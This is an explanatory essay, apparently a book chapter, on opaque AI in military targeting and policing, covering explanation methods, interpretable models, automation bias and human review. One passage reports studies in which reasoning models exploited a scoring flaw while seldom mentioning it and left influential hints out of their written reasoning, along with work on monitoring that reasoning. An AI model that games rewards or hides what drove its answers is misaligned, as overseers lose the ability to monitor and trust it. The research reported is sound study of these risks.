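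A correct match may also identify someone who is not dangerous. Reuters watched officers in Victoria question a man after an alert and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Arrest figures do not capture all the harm from wrong matches. The Metropolitan Police say no false alert has led to an arrest, but in 2024 officers detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the system misidentified him. Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, though the force considers the sample too small to show bias.

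The police could estimate how many people they miss with a field trial like the one in Essex.

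## Opaque models and the limits of explanations

A police officer who doubts a face match can ask the person for identification. An analyst who gets a phone number from a model like SKYNET has no such quick check, so he will want to know why the model picked it, but often nobody can tell him. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, traces this opacity to three sources: owners keep a model secret, the people who deal with it lack technical training, or the model is too large for anyone to follow.

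### What opacity prevents

Secrecy mostly affects outsiders. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, writes that armed forces often withhold details of their systems, including the training data, citing national security, and that this makes outside oversight futile. Journalists and courts then cannot investigate a strike properly, and the people it harmed cannot contest the identification. The same obstacle exists outside the military. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs. Secrecy can also hamper the officials who approve a military system if the manufacturer withholds details from the army that buys it.

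Lack of expertise remains a problem even after full disclosure. A defence lawyer who receives the code and the training data may be unable to use them, and a duty officer may not know whether a score of 0.8 is high. Training and expert witnesses help, but both cost money.

A model can be too large for even its developers to explain its outputs. ResNet-50, an image network from 2015 that is small by current standards, has about 25 million adjustable numbers, or weights, and any one alert depends on most of them. No single weight represents "gun barrel". An engineer could follow every multiplication and still be unable to explain the alert to a commander or a court.

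But she can still test the model. She can run it on a thousand new pictures before anyone approves it, or erase the gun barrel from one picture and see whether the alert disappears. After a wrong strike, an investigator can run the same input again. Outsiders can't run these tests on a secret model, so secrecy is a more serious obstacle for them than opacity, although a court order or a contract could remove it quickly.

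### How explanation methods work

An explanation method shows which inputs influenced a model's output. For pictures, it usually produces a heat map, like the coloured view that drew the submarine officer's attention to the whaler's bow. The simplest heat maps show the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If a toy model computes its score as 3 × (pixel 1) + 0.5 × (pixel 2), the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first gets the stronger colour.

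Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and they can miss important parts of the picture. If a gun barrel has already pushed the score close to its maximum, a small change to the barrel hardly affects the score, and the map stays dark there. Researchers have proposed several fixes. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank picture, turns it into the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. Grad-CAM uses the network's last layer of image features instead of the pixels, and produces a coarse blob over the relevant region. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives crisp outlines.

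LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. The software divides a picture into patches, hides random combinations of them and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to these scores, counting the copies most similar to the original most heavily. A patch with a large weight raised the score. The sum describes the model's behaviour only for pictures close to this one, and it can change depending on how the software draws the patches or fills the hidden ones.

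SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), applies a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Take an invented model that rates phone users on two inputs: trips to a border town (A) and frequent changes of SIM card (B). It gives a score of 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The formula adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

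*A first: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A after B: 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Average: 0.5*

*B first: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. B after A: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Average: 0.3*

The contributions add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. Together, the two inputs raise the score by 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this extra 0.2 equally between them.

A phone record cannot simply lack its travel data, so SHAP replaces that data with values from other people's records, called the baseline. For the same man and the same model, the border trips contribute a lot if the baseline consists of office workers in the capital, but almost nothing if it consists of lorry drivers who all visit the border. Two inputs have only four combinations, but the 80 features in SKYNET would have more than a trillion trillion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses the model's structure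 to simplify the calculation.

The 0.5 measures how much the trips to a border town raised the model's score. It doesn't show that the trips are evidence of anything. If analysts had wrongly labelled many lorry drivers in the training data as members of an armed group, SHAP would still correctly report that the trips raised the score. An analyst who takes "border trips: +0.5" as a further reason to suspect the man is counting the same evidence twice.

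### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, beginning at the output. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that explained the trained network should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomised, although they no longer matched the original map on which pixels raised the score and which lowered it.

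In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that draws the outlines in any picture without using a model. An outlined ship looks like a good explanation of the label "warship" because people would also look at the ship to identify it.

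*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. When a picture shows one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so it may be useful for some purposes. But a pass is also weak evidence, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

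Users also cannot rely on their eyes to spot a bad map, and an officer on duty sees only the picture. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that in some of the 2018 tests, a numerical measure distinguished maps of trained and random networks that looked very similar to the human eye.

### Why the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had seen explanation methods contradict each other in their work. Methods can disagree even when they are working correctly. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 whenever it detects a gun barrel or tracks, and 0 otherwise, and a picture shows both. Hiding either one alone leaves the score at 0.9, so a method that hides one feature at a time assigns zero importance to each, while Shapley's formula assigns 0.45 to each.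 The first method measures how much the score drops when a single feature is hidden, and the second divides the score between the features, but the screen rarely shows the user which method was used.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some methods cannot tell users whether a slightly different input would change the output, which is something users commonly ask. For example, two models might score vehicles by length alone. The first gives 0.6 to every vehicle between six and eight metres. The second also gives 0.6 at seven metres, but its score rises steeply to 0.9 at seven and a half. If both models average 0.2 over the baseline, SHAP reports a contribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for a seven-metre vehicle in both cases. An analyst could not tell from this number that a small measuring error could greatly change the second model's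 score but would not affect the first's.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. They are complete, which means that the contributions add up to the score minus the baseline average, and linear, which means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends on its own effect alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes examples outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to represent functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. Now suppose an inspector wants to find the models that react to small changes in an input, using only these contributions. In the worst case, whatever rule she adopts,

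*detection rate ≤ false positive rate*

She could do as well by tossing a coin.

The theorem's worst-case result has an important limit, because it covers every model that a network could represent, including many that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result may understate how well the methods work in practice, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas an officer looks at a whole bow.

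Another proof, in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), shows that scoring each input's contribution separately can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. The paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then querying the model directly. For example, the crew's software could paint over the harpoon and run the picture again to check whether the harpoon had made the classifier more likely to choose "patrol boat".

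### Do explanations help people notice a faulty model?

In an encouraging early experiment, Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

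Doctors and nurses did much worse in a larger trial. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with the output of a standard model and three with the output of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

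| Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, though chance could explain the difference (95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

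The two experiments differed in task as well as size, since the students were judging the model and the clinicians were judging a patient. The students could notice across ten pictures that snow kept appearing. A bright patch over a bone on one X-ray could indicate a faulty model, something the clinician had overlooked, or nothing. This suggests that explanations are more useful to developers who look for shortcuts across many cases than to a user who has to decide on one alert. That is a guess from two studies, though, and the students also knew far more than the clinicians about how such models fail.

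Later research has mostly found that explanations have small effects. In one study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles. People with an explained prediction did better than people without any help, but only slightly better than people who saw the prediction alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so the true gain may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between methods that show influential inputs, similar examples or what would have changed the answer.

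Explanations can help in some tasks even when the average across tasks doesn't show it. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that heat maps helped experts with visual inspection. A map that points to a fault saves the expert from searching for it, and she can then see for herself whether the fault is real. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a more general account, based on a reanalysis of two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people spot deceptive texts, a task where explanations could supply information that people lacked. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they mostly repeated what readers could already see.

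By that reasoning, a heat map should help an analyst find a small vehicle in a large satellite image. It should help much less with deciding whether the men beside the vehicle are fighters, because it contains no information about them that isn't already in the image.

Designers can also leave out the explanation and have a person and a model judge each case independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested this method on existing data. In 11 of 16 comparisons, it was more accurate than showing people the model's advice with an explanation. It did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51.1% of the time and so were poorly suited to settling disagreements. The method also needs more staff, at least for the disputed cases.

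### Written justifications from language models

A language model can produce a fluent written justification for its answer, which looks like a better explanation than a coloured X-ray. Armed forces have begun to add such models to targeting software, including Maven. Readers may accept the justifications without checking them, and the text may also leave out what actually produced the answer.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their logic. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*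 (2026), persuasive explanations increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving average accuracy. They also made decision times longer and less predictable, which is a drawback for people working under time pressure.

In the critical case, when the AI's advice was wrong, participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, which is no real difference. Explanations improved their decisions overall, but showed no sign of helping them tell good advice from bad. A more hopeful result comes from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how patients understand radiology reports. Some people who were wrong on their own switched to the right answer after reading the explanation of a wrong AI prediction, perhaps because it made them think again.

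The most favourable evidence involves experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases. Some of the radiologists received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not, which may explain part of the second gap. The advantage remained significant after a statistical correction for this difference. It was no longer significant when the researchers used only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed many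 of the cases in which the advice could have made a difference.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their figures give this limited support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, they adopted the wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time.

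A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, and a reader cannot detect the omission from the text alone. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a scoring flaw let them earn points for wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

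These omissions can occur without any intent to deceive. A language model produces its reasoning word by word. Much of its training rewards correct final answers or text that people like, but little of it rewards an accurate account of what influenced the answer.

Both models are now outdated, and later work has narrowed the conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its written reasoning almost always revealed that it had done so. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer reasoning generally made it easier for a second model to detect misbehaviour. Written reasoning therefore seems most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach its answer.

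The hints that matter in targeting may be simple. For example, a file might contain the sentence "headquarters believes this is a command post". A language model could take its conclusion from that sentence in a single step, then justify it with the antennas on the roof and the cars outside. The analyst would see two apparently independent reasons but not the sentence that determined the answer. To check whether the sentence had this effect, the analyst would have to delete it and run the file again, preferably several times, because these models' answers vary.

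### Interpretable models

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models simple enough to understand rather than build an opaque model and explain it afterwards. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, but if explanations match only 90% of the time, users cannot know which 10% are wrong.

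One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within two years. The whole model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin maintains that simple models often match complex ones on data in tables, where each column already means something, and that the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is often a myth.

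A readable model can still be unjust or wrong. The Florida rule openly treats young men differently from young women, and it predicts arrest rather than crime. A rule that rated every man of military age near a certain road as a fighter would be just as readable, so a military lawyer could object to it before the first strike. In an opaque model, the same pattern could stay hidden among millions of weights for months. Rudin's case for interpretable models seems strong for lists of suspects based on phone records. An army that prefers an opaque model there should at least have to show that a simple one performs worse.

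The usual reply is that images and video need complex models, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises tanks from every angle. Rudin proposes giving part of a large network a readable structure. She and her colleagues built a network that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts from its training pictures, and it came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) then showed that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgement. Changes too small to notice, or ordinary image compression, could make the network match a different part.

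*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes another approach with HiT, an image classifier that adds up separate contributions from small patches of the picture, so its heat map shows the actual terms of the sum. The map changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as it should. But each contribution still comes from a complex calculation, so a user can learn that the patch with the bow added most to "warship" without learning what in that patch the network responded to. This is perhaps as far as interpretability currently goes for drone video.

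### Explanation or measured reliability?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher London (2019) questions whether explanations should be required at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. On this view, an army should find out how often a targeting model is wrong, under which conditions and about whom, and should prefer a model with a well-tested low error rate to a less accurate one that people can understand.

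Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that testing a weapon cannot replace understanding how it works, because nobody can measure a risk they have not thought of. Their short paper presents no data, and their standard, taken literally, would also have ruled out aspirin before its mechanism was known. A better argument against relying on tests alone is that an enemy can change its camouflage overnight and make a measured error rate out of date, whereas the bodies of patients taking a tested drug change slowly.

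Explanations cannot fill that gap by themselves, because explanation methods also have error rates that depend on the conditions. But they can suggest what to test. If heat maps keep highlighting the gravel instead of the tank, for example, developers can test the model on tanks parked on grass. A heat map is probably less useful to someone with a single alert and two minutes to decide than a plain statement of what the system was built for, where it fails and what independent evidence exists. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends much the same for doctors.

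To investigate a wrong strike, investigators need the exact input, the version of the model and the threshold in use at the time. With these, they can reproduce the alert, then alter the input piece by piece to find what changes the result, even if nobody can interpret the model's weights. If the force overwrote the video or updated the model without keeping the old version, they cannot do this or check any explanation the software displayed at the time.

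## What human reviewers catch and miss

The main safeguard against a false alert is usually a person who looks at it and decides whether to act. Reviewers sometimes catch the error. The safety staff in Baltimore County recognised that the pupil with the crisp packet had no gun, although the police came anyway. But the doctors in the American hospital study corrected little of their software's bias. In September 2026, witnesses warned the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of military AI, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

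To correct a model, a reviewer needs information that the model did not use, because someone who rechecks the same phone records will mostly repeat the model's mistake. She also needs time to obtain that information and the skill to judge it, including knowledge of where the model tends to fail. She needs the authority to refuse as well, because an analyst with a new satellite image and time to study it still cannot prevent a wrong strike if headquarters ignores her objection.

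### Random advice in a simulated drone war

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people who were free to reject a robot's advice but had little other information. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own opinion, and the participant could change her answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's software disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right, so its opinion was worthless.

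| | Students in a laboratory (135) | Online participants (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by text.

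Giving way to an adviser is not always a mistake. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and the robot is right with probability q, independently of her. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is

*(q × 28%) / (q × 28% + (1 − q) × 72%)*

If the robot is right 90% of the time, this comes to 78% and she should change her answer, but if it is right half the time, this comes to 28% and she should keep it. Nobody told the participants how accurate the robot was or whether any of their answers had been correct, yet the online participants rated it better at the task than themselves, 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. An army could correct such misjudgements by telling its analysts the model's error rate, provided it has measured that rate under current conditions.

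Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not imitate real military procedures. Intelligence analysts can usually look at the picture again, but these participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The experiment shows how far people will follow an untested adviser when they are unsure and cannot check, as happens in some targeting decisions but not all.

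### Who follows the advice

Knowing more about AI might protect people against this. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether the aircraft in each of ten pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, described as coming from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

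Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts the first answer only about half of the time, so they apparently switched in almost half of the disagreements. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20% of their answers after advice, those with a little more changed 25%, and those with the most changed 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more.

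The curve alone doesn't prove this, because half of the advice was right, and in those cases changing one's answer was correct. A fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Some other evidence favours better judgement. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background used the program's advice more accurately. Their success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

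Participants also deferred to human advisers. When the researchers said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, participants followed a human analyst slightly more readily than a program. An army that replaces its software with a confident officer may therefore see much the same deference.

### West Point cadets

Soldiers may behave differently from the public because they train for such decisions. In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the plane's visible features.

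The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as sex and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

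This is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered for a small course bonus. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at recognising the planes, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%. Someone who can see that a wing has the wrong shape has independent information that a person who is guessing lacks. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage.

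Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as a sign that distrust of algorithms is more common than excessive trust. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so there should be roughly 1,580 easy rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to cover rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant. Participants who were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

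### Distrust of algorithms

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) provides better evidence that soldiers can distrust machines. In this field study, people facing ethical military decisions received advice from either a robot or a human. Many questioned the robot's moral understanding, even when they agreed with its suggestion. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None reported following the robot blindly, though people do not always notice what has influenced them. The contrast with the drone experiment may also reflect the task, since someone can consider a program incompetent in ethics and still believe that it interprets photographs better than she does.

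Civilians can also die when people distrust a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Similarly, a warning that a family is in a building doesn't help if the officer has learned to ignore the tool, perhaps because its last five warnings were false.

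### Are people and models better together?

If people sometimes trust a model too much and sometimes too little, a person with a model may do worse than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

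The loss depended on who was better to begin with. Where the AI was the better of the two, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). Where the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite used the same procedure for three tasks, including these two:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
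| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one overrule the AI in the wrong cases. For targeting, this suggests that human review is weakest where the model has the greatest advantage over the reviewer, such as finding a pattern among millions of phone records.

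An army may have reason to keep a human reviewer even when the model is more accurate. Most of these experiments count all errors equally, but a reviewer who can veto attacks changes the mix of errors. In an invented example, a model raises 100 alerts, of which 80 are correct. Attacking on every alert would be the right decision 80% of the time. If a reviewer rejects 10 of the 20 false alerts and 12 of the 80 correct ones, 78 decisions are right (10 rejections and 68 attacks). Accuracy falls to 78%, but the number of wrong attacks also falls, from 20 to 10.

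The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten included conditions with feedback, in which participants were told the right answers. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Without feedback, people and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17). With feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.12), though neither figure differed clearly from zero. AI explanations were associated with a clear loss in studies without feedback and a probable gain in studies with it.

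None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. The idea is still plausible, because a reviewer who never hears which alerts were false can't learn what false alerts look like. Military analysts often don't get this feedback, but exercises can supply some of the missing experience. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recommends drills in which the software gives plausible but wrong recommendations and operators practise overruling it.

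### Twenty-nine minutes a target

Participants in experiments of this kind see a few pictures over a few minutes, so the results provide little evidence about a heavy workload. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds. But those rounds had both a shorter time limit and more heavily obscured planes, and either could explain the increase.

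Simple arithmetic shows why time matters. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets and a proper review of each takes two hours. The whole list requires 2,000 staff hours. Twenty analysts who work 12-hour days for two days have

*20 × 12 × 2 = 480 hours*

or 29 minutes a target, with no allowance for meals or handovers. A full review would take 84 analysts, or more than eight days.

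The analysts have to read the file that the software has assembled, which might take 20 minutes. Ordering a new satellite picture or asking someone who knows the neighbourhood takes longer, so when the analysts shorten their review, they will probably drop these sources of independent information first.

The approval rates from the earlier phone example show how serious this could be. If half of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, analysts with independent evidence would approve 425 of the 500 real targets (85%) and 25 of the 500 wrong ones (5%). Analysts who only reread the software's file would approve just as many real targets, but also 400 of the wrong ones (80%).

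| | Real targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of all 1,000 (2,000 hours) | 425 | 25 |
| Hurried review of all 1,000 (480 hours) | 425 | 400 |
| Full review of 240, no attack on the rest (480 hours) | 102 | 6 |

With the same 480 hours, the army can review the whole list badly or a quarter of it well. Reviewing only a quarter gives up 323 real targets but spares 394 wrong ones. A commander under attack might still choose to review the whole list, but he should understand this tradeoff when he does.

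Software that reduces staffing can make this problem worse. With the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. Comparisons like this usually measure how fast a unit handles targets, not how many errors it catches. Cutting staff who only copied coordinates from one screen to another does little harm, but if some of them checked the identifications, the army has removed reviewers just as the number of proposed targets rises.

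### Authority to refuse

The experiments test the effect of authority least of all, because participants faced no penalty for refusing, such as losing a promotion for approving too few targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could cause the same errors by ordering its staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. The commanders who wrote the procedure would then be at fault, and better training for operators would not fix the problem.

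A commander can detect some failures of review from the records. If one in ten of the model's alerts is false and reviewers reject only 2% of all alerts, they must be approving at least eight of every ten false ones. The commander can't tell from the rejection rate whether reviewers lack evidence, time or the confidence to object. The calculation also requires an estimate of the model's precision from a source other than the reviewers' approvals.

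### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. The Patriot was highly automated, but it classified objects on its radar using rules written by engineers, not machine learning. These losses are therefore not evidence about training data, but they show what can happen when a crew has to check a computer's classification in a hurry.

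The British inquiry found faults in the identification logic, procedures and equipment, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The separate electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly did not. By the inquiry's account, the crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

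Horowitz and Kahn, drawing on investigations of both accidents, describe several human and machine failures that occurred together. An error in an automated aid triggered them, and an established practice of relying on the automated settings made them more likely. Those who fired on the Tornado therefore had formal authority to hold fire but lacked the other things a reviewer needs. Their only independent check had failed silently, and a missing friendly signal looks the same whether the aircraft is hostile or its equipment is broken.

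Being more sceptical of the computer would have helped the crew only if they had also had another source to consult, such as a reliable link to a headquarters that knew which friendly aircraft were returning. Waiting was also risky, because if the object had been a missile, it could have killed them.

### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Police detectives searching for an unknown suspect usually have far more than a minute. Even so, by June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, had identified at least 15 people whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes a further case, so the total may now be higher.

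Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that the ACLU counts documented cases and does not estimate the national total. Nobody has counted the false matches that detectives noticed and dropped, either. The cases therefore show how human review fails, but they can't be used to calculate how often it does.

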